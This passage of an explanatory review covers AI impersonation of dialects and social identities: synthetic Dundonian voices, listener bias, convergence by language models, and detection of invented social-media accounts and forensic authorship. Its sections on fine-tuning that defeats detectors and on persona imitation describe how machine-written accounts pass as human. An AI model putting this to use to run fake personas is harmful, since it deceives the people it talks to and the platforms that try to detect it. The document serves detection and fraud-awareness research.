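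Most of these models are small or at least a year old, but newer ones still have the problem, according to *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The largest category of errors was ambiguous framing, at 37.3%, while outright invention made up only 11.2%. The models more often distorted the tone of an expression or flattened its social meaning than stated something false, so a Saudi reader might understand every word of a message and still find it slightly off.

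### Synthetic voices in Dundonian Scots

Dundonian is the variety of Scots spoken in Dundee. In *Eh?*, Neil Kirk (2025), a psychologist at the city's Abertay University, tested whether listeners could tell human voices from AI-enhanced ones in Dundonian and in Scottish Standard English. He started with natural recordings of male speakers saying six phrases in both varieties, then used software to give each speaker a new voice. One phrase, "The dog had five puppies", became "The doag had fev puppies" in Dundonian, according to Abertay University's *Study shows that AI can convincingly mimic regional dialects*.

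A real speaker said each of these phrases before the software changed the voice, and no language model wrote them. The experiments therefore test whether people notice an artificial voice, not whether a machine can compose Dundonian or work out how to pronounce it. Listeners judged only whether a voice was human or AI, not whether the speaker came from Dundee.

Two groups of 100 people took part, one mostly Scottish and the other from southern and eastern England. Abertay University reports that the Scottish group correctly identified voices as human or synthetic 57% of the time and the English group 52%, where guessing would give 50%. A low score could mean either that the voices sound alike or that the listener calls nearly everything human.

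### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates these two things. Let *H* be the share of human voices that a listener calls human, and *F* the share of AI voices that the listener calls human. The function *z* turns each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and higher shares give higher numbers. Sensitivity, written *d′*, and bias, written *c*, are then

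*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of 0 means the listener cannot tell the voices apart. A negative *c* means the listener leans towards answering "human", and a positive *c* means the listener leans towards "AI".

Suppose a listener labels 80% of human voices and 60% of AI voices as human. Since *z*(80%) is about 0.84 and *z*(60%) is about 0.25, *d′* is about 0.6 and *c* is about −0.55. This listener can partly tell the voices apart but clearly leans towards answering "human".

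A second listener with the same *d′* but no bias toward either answer would call about 62% of human voices and 38% of AI voices human. If half of the voices are AI, the two listeners are almost equally accurate, with the first right 60% of the time and the second 62%. But the first accepts 60% of the AI voices as human and the second only 38%, so for fraud, a listener's bias can matter more than their ability to tell the voices apart.

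In *Eh?*, the Scottish group distinguished human from synthetic voices better than chance, and dialect made no significant difference to their sensitivity. They were biased towards answering "human", mainly for Dundonian voices. The English group had lower sensitivity, and their bias towards "human" was more even across the two varieties.

Kirk's explanation is that Scottish people are used to technology that neither understands them nor sounds like them. In an interview with Quinn in *Too Authentic to be Synthetic*, he asked why, "if technology has never spoken like you", you would expect it to start now. On this account, English listeners may treat both varieties alike because they have no such experience of either. The experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Kirk did not change what listeners expected until the follow-up study.

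The results also depend on how good the software is. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 50 listeners distinguished human voices from generic AI voices with an average *d′* of 1.30. A listener with that sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would be right about 74% of the time. Those voices were not based on the same recordings as Kirk's, so the comparison cannot show why his were harder to detect.

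### Telling listeners what AI can do

Kirk's follow-up, *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (2026), tested short messages on 300 Scottish listeners in two experiments of 150. "MINDSET" is Kirk's name for the expectation that technology cannot speak minority and regional varieties. In the first experiment, a message that AI can convincingly produce Scottish accents and dialects reduced the number of "human" answers. In the second, a warning about the risk of deception had no measurable effect by itself, but it worked when Kirk combined it with the information about AI's abilities. A general warning may not help people who still believe that a local voice must be real.

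The messages made listeners more cautious but did not improve their ability to tell the voices apart, according to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*. In the terms above, they changed *c* but not *d′*. Quinn writes that the messages roughly doubled how often people recognised synthetic voices. That increase does not by itself show greater skill, because anyone who answers "AI" more often will catch more AI voices and also reject more human ones.

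This has a drawback, which Kirk acknowledges. Suppose a message made the first listener above respond like the second, and that 10 in every 1,000 calls used an AI voice. The listener would catch about two more of the AI calls but wrongly doubt about 180 more genuine callers. That may still be worthwhile if doubting a caller only means ringing the bank back on its published number, and if believing a false one could lose someone their savings. It would not be worthwhile if people started hanging up on their relatives.

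Training listeners to hear the difference would avoid this drawback, but it may not work. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

### Listeners and faked human accents

Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, tested who can tell when a person is faking an accent. The study covered seven accents: Belfast, Dublin, Glasgow, northeast England, Bristol, Essex and received pronunciation, the standard British accent. Speakers of each accent recorded a set of sentences and then tried to imitate recordings of the other accents. The researchers kept the six imitations of each accent that they judged closest to the real one.

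In the larger of two rounds, 934 people from Britain and Ireland heard equal numbers of clips with genuine and fake accents and said which were fake. They were right in 61.59% of 11,672 answers. People who spoke the accent did better. They were probably right between 65% and 76% of the time, compared with 57% to 66% for people who spoke none of the seven accents. The clips lasted about two seconds on average and the fakes were only the best imitations, so people may do better against an ordinary mimic who has to keep talking. But the listeners knew that some of the speakers were faking, and people may do worse without that warning.

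When Goodman and colleagues combined the two rounds, local listeners from Glasgow, Dublin and northeast England had a clear advantage, but speakers of received pronunciation did not. In a follow-up with the same title, Goodman and Foley (2025) repeated the test online with 2,033 people, most of them in the United States. Listeners from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow again did best, though each city had only 28 to 42 listeners. Received pronunciation speakers again did no better than outsiders.

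Goodman and colleagues suggest that long conflict with southeast England taught people in these places to listen for outsiders. This is speculative, as none of their experiments measured conflict. A simpler possibility is that outsiders know some accents better than others. People across Britain hear received pronunciation on television, so they may know it nearly as well as its speakers do. Far fewer people outside Glasgow have heard enough Glaswegian to notice a slightly wrong vowel. Similarly, in the Imitation Game, blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind.

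### Weak writing and weak suspicion

Local knowledge helped people catch human mimics, but it may have made Kirk's Scottish listeners too trusting of Dundonian voices. These results are compatible because a mimic from Essex has to produce Glaswegian vowels and will get some of them wrong. In Kirk's recordings, a real Dundonian speaker had supplied the vowels, so a local listening for mistakes would find few or none. The Scottish group was still better overall than the English group at telling the voices apart.

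Nobody seems to have tested the full combination, in which a model writes the dialect, software speaks it and local people judge whether the speaker is one of them. The existing evidence on text and voice suggests opposite results. Models write small dialects badly, so a local reader would have a good chance of noticing, but hearing a small dialect can make listeners less suspicious because they don't expect a machine to use it.

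Both weaknesses probably arose because developers have long built language technology around a few standard varieties, but they may not disappear together. Developers can improve a model's dialect with more training, as Painter and colleagues did for Indian and Northern British English, while the public may go on believing for years that machines can't speak it. Something similar has already happened in writing. In Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish experiment, judges who took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human were usually wrong.

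## Adapting to a conversation partner

The 67-year-old from Akron might write "devil strip" to a neighbour but "the grass by the road" to someone in London. An impostor in a live chat has to adjust in the same way. The social psychologist Howard Giles began developing communication accommodation theory, which deals with such adjustments, in the early 1970s.

### Convergence, divergence and over-accommodation

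Convergence means becoming more like the other person in a conversation, for instance in accent, speed or vocabulary. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007) argues that people converge mainly to communicate well and to win approval, since people tend to like those who resemble them. Money can also be a motive. A travel agent in Wales shifted her pronunciation towards each client's, and sales staff in Taiwan converged more to their customers than the customers did to them.

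Divergence means emphasising differences, usually to assert group membership. Giles, Coupland and Coupland's *Communication, context, and consequence* describes an experiment in which a very English-sounding speaker questioned people learning Welsh. When he challenged them for learning a "dying language with a dismal future", they broadened their Welsh accents. Some added Welsh words, and one woman said nothing for a while and then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. A speaker can also keep the same style whoever is listening, which Giles calls maintenance.

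Over-accommodation means adjusting too much, often to a stereotype of the listener. Younger people sometimes speak to older ones very slowly, in simple sentences and with exaggerated politeness, whatever the older person's abilities. They usually mean well, but most recipients find it demeaning. Some frail residents of care homes, however, liked the baby talk that more independent residents resented.

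### Why a conversation is a harder test

In a conversation, an impostor has to adjust to the other person's replies by a believable amount, whereas someone writing a single post can polish it for one imagined audience. Real speakers often move only part of the way towards their partner's style. Someone who talks at 50 words a minute may speed up to 75 with a partner who talks at 100. Speakers may also converge on one feature and diverge on another. In one study that Giles and colleagues cite, women talking with men moved towards the men in how much they said and how often they interrupted, but away from them in how much they laughed.

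Speakers also behave differently with members of their own group than with outsiders. In another study, Black female students were less expressive with white partners than with other Black women, while white students became more expressive with Black partners. An impostor who has learned how a group sounds to outsiders may therefore know little about how its members talk among themselves.

A failure to converge does not prove that someone is an impostor. When a researcher in Montreal asked pedestrians for directions in French, 30% of English speakers answered in English, even when they knew enough French to reply. Only 3% of French speakers answered in French when he asked in English. Giles and Ogay attribute the difference to the higher status that English speakers traditionally had in the city. A judge therefore needs to know how real members of the group behave with that kind of partner.

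### Measuring convergence

A standard measure comes from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*. It asks whether a marker in one person's turn makes the same marker more likely in the other's reply:

convergence = P(reply has the marker, given that the previous turn had it) − P(reply has the marker)

Suppose someone uses a negative word such as "not" in 60% of their replies to turns that contain one, and in 45% of all their replies. The score for this marker is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. A score below zero means divergence. The markers are usually classes of function words.

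Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee applied the measure to 220,579 exchanges from film scripts. The characters converged on all nine classes of function words, though less than real Twitter users did. Scriptwriters reproduce some of the effect even though they invent both sides of a conversation and have no partner to please, so convergence is poor evidence that a speaker is real.

The measure ignores whether someone talks differently to different people, and whether they gradually grow more like their partner. The score also depends on how often the partner uses the marker, so the same behaviour can produce very different scores. In the example above, if the partner uses a negative word in half of their turns, 30% of the replies to the other half must contain one to give 45% overall. If the partner used one in 90% of turns and the replies followed the same pattern, the overall figure would be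 57% and the score only 0.03.

### Models taking over a human's part

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models take over one speaker's part in existing conversations, starting at the sixth turn. The conversations came from everyday dialogues by English learners, film scripts and radio interviews. The researchers compared each model's reply with the original human reply and with a random line from the same collection.

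They measured how closely a reply matched the previous turn in length, function words, proper nouns and other vocabulary. For length and function words they used

similarity = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the values for the two turns. A 30-word reply to a 10-word turn scores 0.5 for length.

In 44 of 48 comparisons, the models' function words matched the previous turn better than those in random lines did. The models often matched the previous turn more closely than people did, in 62.5% of comparisons for length and 79% for reusing words. Convergence was generally strongest in models trained only to continue text and weaker in versions trained further as chatbots. The Gemma chatbots matched articles, conjunctions and impersonal pronouns less closely than people did.

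Some of these differences have little to do with adaptation. The Gemma chatbots used conjunctions too often whatever the other speaker wrote. When a shop assistant in one dialogue pointed out where the medicine was, the largest text-continuing Gemma model replied "Thank you", while the chatbot version replied "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The largest text-continuing Llama model, by contrast, used few quantifiers such as "some", so it matched every partner who used none.

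### ChatGPT and its users

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at the time. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. For comparison, it used two collections of English conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. The table gives the English convergence scores, calculated with Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee's measure.

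| Who is adapting | All function words | Negative words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu support | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| People giving Ubuntu support | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT converged about twice as much as its users on function words and three times as much on nouns. It also converged more than its users in the other seven languages. The users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other.

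Message length may explain part of the gap. The ChatGPT conversations contain about ten times as many words per exchange as the Ubuntu ones, and a long answer has more room to repeat a user's nouns. If ChatGPT's turns are much longer than its users', nearly all of its turns will also contain most function words, which lowers the users' scores, as in the 90% example above.

*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) also found an imbalance, using a different method. It tested whether each turn in 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o resembled the partner's previous turn more than it resembled a turn from an unrelated conversation. The model adapted strongly in its first reply and then levelled off, while users moved towards it gradually and only in their pronouns. In 500 conversations between people, the partners' function words became slightly less alike over time, if they changed at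 all. Blevins found no consistent trend over time, but that study measured reactions to the previous turn, which can stay constant while two people's styles slowly grow closer.

### Matching a user's dialect

A model that copies a user's nouns and negatives may still not adopt the user's dialect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in six other varieties, including African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They compared the replies to each pair of requests, ignoring phrases that a model had copied from the request. A score of 0 means the replies to dialect requests contained no more dialect than the replies to Standard American English requests, and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did.

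Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 for African American English, but 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling and 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. The low scores do not show that the chatbots can't write African American English. When Kou and colleagues asked one open model to reply in the user's variety, it used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. In speech, *SPEARBench* (2026) also found little or no correlation between the accent of a question and the accent of a model's answer.

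Kou and colleagues then tried to train a small model to match the user's level of dialect. Their training examples favoured replies with about as much dialect as the user's message over both standard replies and replies full of dialect. For users of Standard English, the examples favoured standard replies. The table compares this calibrated training with training that rewarded only dialect and with a control that rewarded neither matching nor dialect.

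| Training | Score on dialect features absent from training | Dialect features per 100 words to Standard English users | Singlish, relative to the user's amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dialect only | 0.045 | 0.57 | 2.59 |
| Calibrated | 0.176 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Getting a model to use the right amount of dialect seems much harder than getting it to use more. The calibrated model stopped using dialect with people who didn't use it and no longer overdid Singlish. But it used only 17% as much African American English as the user, adjusted only weakly to the amount of Singlish in a request, and kept using some dialect after users asked for Standard English. It failed three of the five criteria that the researchers had set in advance, and the method barely worked on a larger model.

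### Would too much convergence expose an impostor?

An analyst might be able to detect that ChatGPT adapts more than its users do, but probably not in one chat. ChatGPT's function-word score exceeds its users' by 0.033, which means about three more replies repeat a marker for every hundred that follow one. If a marker appears in roughly half of all replies, an analyst would need about 1,800 such replies to detect this difference reliably. Combining nine independent classes of words would reduce this to about 200, still more than most conversations contain. The gap for nouns is large enough to detect with far fewer replies, but an analyst would first have to rule out length and topic as causes.

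The scores also come from ChatGPT acting as an assistant. A model playing a bored teenager or a suspicious pensioner may give shorter answers and repeat less of the question. None of these studies tested that, or whether readers notice when a model converges too much.

Convergence could instead help a model pass as someone it is not by making it more likeable. Giles and Ogay report that people generally find converging speakers more attractive and cooperative, and Blevins and colleagues warn that human-like convergence may lead users to trust an unreliable model. But *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) found the opposite with a companion chatbot. In the study, 162 Americans chatted for ten minutes with either a version that kept one style or a version that adjusted its style to theirs at every turn. People were less satisfied with the adjusting version, by about a third of a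 standard deviation, and rated it as less adaptive.

Brandt and Wang suggest that the constant changes made the chatbot seem incoherent. If so, an impostor who copies every change in a partner's style could lose the consistent personality that makes an identity believable. However, their participants knew they were talking to software.

### Holding an identity while adapting

An impersonator has to adapt to its conversation partner while still sounding like the person it is impersonating. Convergence scores measure only the adaptation. A model playing the Akron pensioner could get a perfect score with a Londoner by writing like a Londoner, even though it would no longer sound like someone from Akron.

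An experiment could separate the two by giving a model one identity and having it talk to both insiders and outsiders. Real members of the group would have the same conversations. The model would also have them without an assigned identity, to show how much it mirrors any partner by default. The invented figures below are local features per 1,000 words.

| Writer | Talking to someone from Akron | Talking to someone from London |
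|---|---|---|
| Real Akron resident | 4 | 2 |
| Model that mirrors its partner | 4 | 0 |
| Model that plays a fixed caricature | 6 | 6 |

A model that mirrors its partner's speech looks exactly like a real Akron resident when it talks with people from Akron. Only its conversations with Londoners show that it has no Akron speech of its own. Insider judges could then assess whether the shifts in speech between partners seemed natural and were the right size.

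No published study appears to have run this experiment with a social or regional identity. Kou and colleagues varied the user's dialect but gave the model no identity to keep. Basoah and colleagues tested assistants that used African American English, but only in single exchanges. In Blevins and colleagues' study, models replaced one speaker partway through a conversation. Their first replies, like the real ones, mostly resembled that speaker's earlier turns more than the other speaker's. This suggests that a model can keep two speakers' styles apart, but these models had real messages from both speakers to copy. A model playing an invented pensioner would have no earlier messages from the pensioner.

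The closest test of an assigned persona gives a less encouraging result. In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one of two opposite personalities and had it write personal stories. A simple classifier could tell the two apart by word choice 98.5% of the time, but only 66% of the time when the model had first read a story by the opposite personality (chance is 50%). The outgoing, agreeable personality moved further towards the other's language, yet its answers to a personality questionnaire stayed consistent. A model may therefore still describe its persona correctly after its writing style has drifted away from it. The test used an old model and a single exchange, and some of the similarity in language may come from the content of the stories.

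Models can lose their assigned role in longer conversations. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate with each other as customers and sellers in more than 2,500 conversations. Some models playing customers began to talk like the seller, and one offered the hotel's own package to the hotel. Depending on the model, this happened in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, typically after seven or more turns. Stronger instructions made it less common but did not prevent it. A human partner might have steered the model back to its role, or noticed the slip and become suspicious.

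Some of these failures may come from the software around the model. *SPASM* (2026) found that echoing was common when the software joined all the messages together, and that it disappeared when the software presented the conversation to each model differently. Models can also adapt without giving up an assigned position. In *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026), eight simulated environmentalists acknowledged an economic argument and moved one point towards it, but stayed on the environmental side. This is partial convergence of opinion, and a convincing impersonation would need to limit convergence in dialect and style too.

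## Detecting invented social media users

Authorship verification requires genuine earlier writing, and an invented person such as the Akron pensioner has none. The account's older posts don't help, because the same impostor produced those too. An analyst must instead look for signs that a model wrote the text, a mismatch between the language and the claimed group, or signs that several accounts share one author.

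It is hard to tell from a few posts whether a user's writing fits the group they claim to belong to. Many people in Akron never write "devil strip", the local term for the grass between the sidewalk and the street, so its absence is weak evidence that a user isn't from there. Overuse of such terms becomes visible only across many posts. Most detection research looks for machine-generated text rather than for a mismatch with the claimed group.

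### Imitated users on X, Bluesky and Reddit

Pagan and colleagues had their nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of 250 users from X, 492 from a political forum on Reddit and 59 from Bluesky, where each "user" was a cluster of similar accounts. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and model replies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and tested it on replies it had not seen.

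The researchers began with a plain request for a reply and added one aid at a time. A persona description based on the user's earlier replies had almost no effect and sometimes made the output slightly easier to detect. With only this description, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. Adding examples of the user's real replies lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related past posts by the user lowered it by another 2 to 10.

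Fine-tuning came last. It made many of the chatbot versions harder to detect, but it made some models that only continue text much easier to detect. Even when the researchers picked the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies, the classifier was correct about 70–80% of the time.

The two aids that worked consistently both consisted of a real person's writing. An invented user has no such writing, so the condition closest to this case is the persona description alone, where the classifier did best.

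Emotion was the most persistent clue. The replies differed from human ones in how hostile they were, even after the aids had brought hashtags and emojis closer to normal. Average word length then became the strongest clue. Models also share some habits, which makes detection easier. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) tested 16 models by having them continue English and Czech texts of many kinds. Most shifted the English texts in similar directions, for instance from a chatty style towards an informational one. But some kept very close to the original style, so these shared habits are only tendencies.

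The aids that made replies harder to detect also moved them further from what the real user had said. Pagan and colleagues measured this with a similarity score, where 1 is identical in meaning and 0 is unrelated. The median score fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. When the researchers instead picked the candidate reply closest in meaning to the real one, the Bluesky median rose to 0.51, but the replies did not become consistently harder to detect.

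This trade-off matters mainly to researchers who want models to stand in for real people, because someone running an invented account has no real reply to match. The scores also lack a human benchmark. Two people answering the same post may say quite different things, so a score of 0.2 could be better than it looks.

### Fine-tuned models

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, considered the problem from the perspective of someone faking public support for a cause. They collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on 11 disputed subjects, such as Brexit and abortion, and had GPT and Llama models write tweets expressing the same opinions. They also tested versions of these models fine-tuned on unrelated tweets. The fine-tuning cost at most $26 per model and taught the models to imitate tweets in general rather than a particular user, which is closer to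 inventing a person.

The table shows how often different judges were right about posts by GPT-4o. Guessing would again give 50%.

| Judge | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Detector trained on a related fine-tuned model's posts | 78.2% | 69.4% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, a free detector, with its default settings | 56.9% | 49.9% |
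| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the obvious differences. Tweets from ordinary GPT-4o almost always contained more emojis than human tweets, while the fine-tuned version used about as many as people did. Larger models were also harder to detect. The detector with full access was right 83.8% of the time for the smallest fine-tuned Llama model, compared with 71.6% for GPT-4o.

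Dawkins and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot work unless the defender has the exact model that wrote the posts. Their results support this for the ready-made detectors, but less clearly for the trained ones. On posts by fine-tuned GPT-4o, a detector trained on a related model's posts was only about two percentage points less accurate than one trained on fine-tuned GPT-4o's own posts. But the related model was trained on the same collection of tweets, and a real defender could not be sure of finding a similar one. A detector trained on posts by ordinary GPT-4o, which anyone can obtain, was right only 50.5% of the time.

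### Why the two studies differ

Fine-tuning had mixed effects in the study by Pagan and colleagues but lowered detection accuracy by 28 percentage points in the study by Dawkins and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from what the models without fine-tuning were given. In Pagan's study, they already had a user's replies and past posts to copy, while in Dawkins's they had only a topic and an opinion. When Dawkins and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o a human tweet to vary, detection accuracy fell from 99.9% to 86.7% without any fine-tuning.

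The type of model matters too. Dawkins and colleagues used only chatbots, and chatbots also gained the most from fine-tuning in Pagan and colleagues' experiment. In a later test, *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* by Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), fine-tuning made a small chatbot's replies harder to identify. A classifier sorted replies on X into those by people, by the chatbot and by its fine-tuned version. Each category was scored from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missed or wrongly included replies. The ordinary chatbot's replies scored 0.80 in English and 0.83 in German, and the fine-tuned version's scored 0.64 and 0.69.

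The studies agree more closely on how well detection can work against a good imitation. Pagan and colleagues report 70–80% and Dawkins and colleagues report 71.6%, both using detectors trained on output from the model under test. A platform would seldom have such a sample, so these figures are closer to a best case for this type of detector than to what a platform should expect.

### Newer detectors and short posts

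The best detectors have since become far more accurate on longer texts. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models to identify who or what wrote each of tens of thousands of documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialised detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. On a smaller sample, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

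These documents were mostly essays, news, fiction, reviews and academic writing, and they averaged 751 words, whereas the Akron pensioner's comment has 30. The results are therefore weak evidence about short posts, especially those written by a model fine-tuned on social media.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They had two open models imitate 6,326 real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, then trained detectors on the results. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.97 on single posts imitating users it had not seen. It did better on posts of more than 150 characters (0.99) than on those under 50 (0.92), and posts from the larger model were slightly harder to detect. None of the existing detectors they tried scored above 0.70 on the same posts.

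The new detectors also struggled with unfamiliar material. Their best AUC for a single post was only 0.72 on a collection of tweets from real AI-run accounts. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* that detectors become much less accurate when the subject matter or the generating model changes.

Tailoring a text to an audience seems to affect detection less. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities Targeting Groups and Social-Media* (2026), existing detectors caught 72% of texts that models had tailored well to a group or platform and 80% of untailored ones. But these texts were written for groups such as European conservatives, not as if by their members.

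### Base rates

Pagan et al. and Dawkins et al. tested their detectors on equal numbers of human and machine texts. If most accounts on a real platform are genuine, a far larger share of the detectors' flags will be wrong there than in these tests.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts are synthetic, and that a test is right 75% of the time on both kinds. It will correctly flag 75 synthetic accounts and wrongly flag 2,475 of the 9,900 genuine ones. The share of flags that are correct is

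*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

where *p* is the share of accounts that are synthetic, *s* the share of synthetic accounts that the test flags, and *f* the share of genuine accounts that it flags. Here the result is 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.2475), or about 3%. If half of the accounts were synthetic, the same test would be right in 75% of its flags. Overall accuracy is no guide either, since someone who called every account genuine would be right 99% of the time and catch nobody.

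When synthetic accounts are rare, reducing false flags helps much more than catching more of them. If the test caught all 100 synthetic accounts but still flagged a quarter of the genuine ones, only 4% of its flags would be correct. If it caught 75 but flagged only 1% of the genuine accounts, 43% of its flags would be correct.

At the rates Desai and colleagues report for Gemini, the test would catch 97 synthetic accounts and wrongly flag about one of the 9,900 genuine accounts. Nobody has shown that the rate of false flags would be this low on short posts. Even among recent news articles that Pangram had judged human, Gemini flagged 0.5% as machine-written, though some of those flags may have been correct. At that rate, the test would wrongly flag about 50 genuine accounts.

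The errors may also affect some groups more than others, as they did with the Chinese students' essays. A platform looking for fake members of a minority could remove real ones.

### Pooling an account's posts

A platform usually has more than one post from an account, and combining the test results from several posts can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the platform runs the 75% test on 20 posts from each account, the test's mistakes on different posts are independent, and the platform flags an account only if the test classifies at least 12 of its posts as machine-written. The platform would then catch about 96 of the 100 synthetic accounts and wrongly flag about 9 of the 9,900 genuine ones.

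Pooling also worked well on real AI-run accounts. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged one detector's scores over all of an account's posts, its AUC rose from 0.72 for single posts to 0.99. Twenty posts were enough to reach an AUC of about 0.97.

A detector with an AUC of 0.97 can still produce more false flags than correct ones. If the scores of genuine and synthetic accounts follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 1% of genuine accounts would catch about 63% of synthetic ones. Among the 10,000 accounts, it would produce 63 correct flags and 99 false ones. The real AI-run accounts were also fairly easy cases, because researchers had found them through posts that revealed they were running on AI, and the collection predates current models.

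Pooling helps less when a detector that misjudges one of a person's posts tends to misjudge the others too. This is one likely reason that pooling 20 posts raised the AUC from 0.72 to only 0.97. Under the same bell-curve assumption, 20 independent posts should have raised it to about 0.995.

Suppose 2% of genuine users, or 198 people, write in a careful, formal way that makes the 75% test flag three-quarters of their posts. The 12-post rule would wrongly flag about 190 of them, and examining more posts from each person would make these errors more likely.

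Pooling also works only if each post carries some signal. GPTZero did no better than guessing on posts from fine-tuned GPT-4o, so combining its results would not help. A test that was right 54% of the time on both kinds of post, about as often as the people in Dawkins and colleagues' study, would need roughly 900 independent posts to match the accuracy of the 75% test with 20. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) found in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* that even disguised machine text became distinguishable again as they pooled more of it, though sometimes only with dozens of documents.

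Pooling an account's posts could establish beyond doubt that a model worded them, but this would not prove that the user is invented. A real 67-year-old from Akron may use a chatbot to tidy up every post, perhaps because English is their second language.

### One author behind several accounts

An operator may run many accounts that each post only once or twice, which leaves too little text to judge any of them alone. An analyst can then pool posts across accounts, but needs to group them by something other than the detector's scores. If the analyst picks twenty accounts because their posts look machine-written, their average score will be high whoever wrote them. It is fairer to test a group of accounts that appeared on the same day and always post within minutes of each other.

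Two accounts that write in a similar style may not share an operator. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the developer behind 98% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But many unconnected people use the same developer's chatbot, so tracing two accounts to one developer does not show that they share an operator. Knowing the exact model would leave fewer possible operators, but Claude Fable 5.2 identified it in only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

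Recognising individual human writers doesn't reliably reveal invented ones either. From a single comment, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by the most active Reddit users, but only 2% of those by users who had posted nothing in that forum during the previous year. It would usually fail to recognise a real pensioner who had just joined, so its failure to recognise a user doesn't show that the user is invented.

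Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining text with other evidence, such as an account's name, photograph and posting frequency, and whether groups of accounts act together. This evidence can link accounts even when each post on its own could have come from a real person.

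## Imitating real authors against forensic verification

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie during a round-the-world cruise, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. Debbie used a lot of semicolons and Jamie very few, so the semicolons in the later emails seemed at first to point to her. But Jamie had noticed only that she liked semicolons, not how she used them. The later emails contained even more semicolons than she had ever used, and they followed Jamie's grammar, according to CREST.

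Analysts could discover this because Debbie was a real person who had left genuine emails to compare. But an analyst who already knows whom the police suspect may see that person's habits everywhere. Grant and Grieve (2022) describe in *The Starbuck Case* how they guarded against this bias by giving the two analysts separate roles.

In an earlier British case, someone sent text messages from Jenny Nicholl's phone after she disappeared in 2005. A court later convicted her lover, David Hodgson, of her murder. In *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers*, Grant reports that Nicholl's messages differed less from each other than from Hodgson's, and that the disputed messages were closer to his style. The comparison can show which of the two people is the closer match, but not how many others write like Hodgson.

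### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio takes other possible writers into account:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the same person wrote both texts) / P(evidence, if different people did)

Suppose software finds that a disputed email resembles Debbie's known emails to a certain degree. That degree of resemblance occurs in 12% of comparisons between texts by the same person and in 3% of comparisons between texts by different people. The likelihood ratio is 0.12/0.03 = 4, so the resemblance is four times as probable if Debbie wrote the email as if someone else did.

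This does not mean she probably wrote it. If the other evidence put the odds of her being the author at 1 to 9 (a 10% probability), the new odds are 4 to 9 (about 31%). The court has to weigh that other evidence itself, because the analyst supplies only the ratio.

Researchers often report the logarithm of the ratio. A positive value supports the same author, a negative value supports different authors, and zero supports neither.

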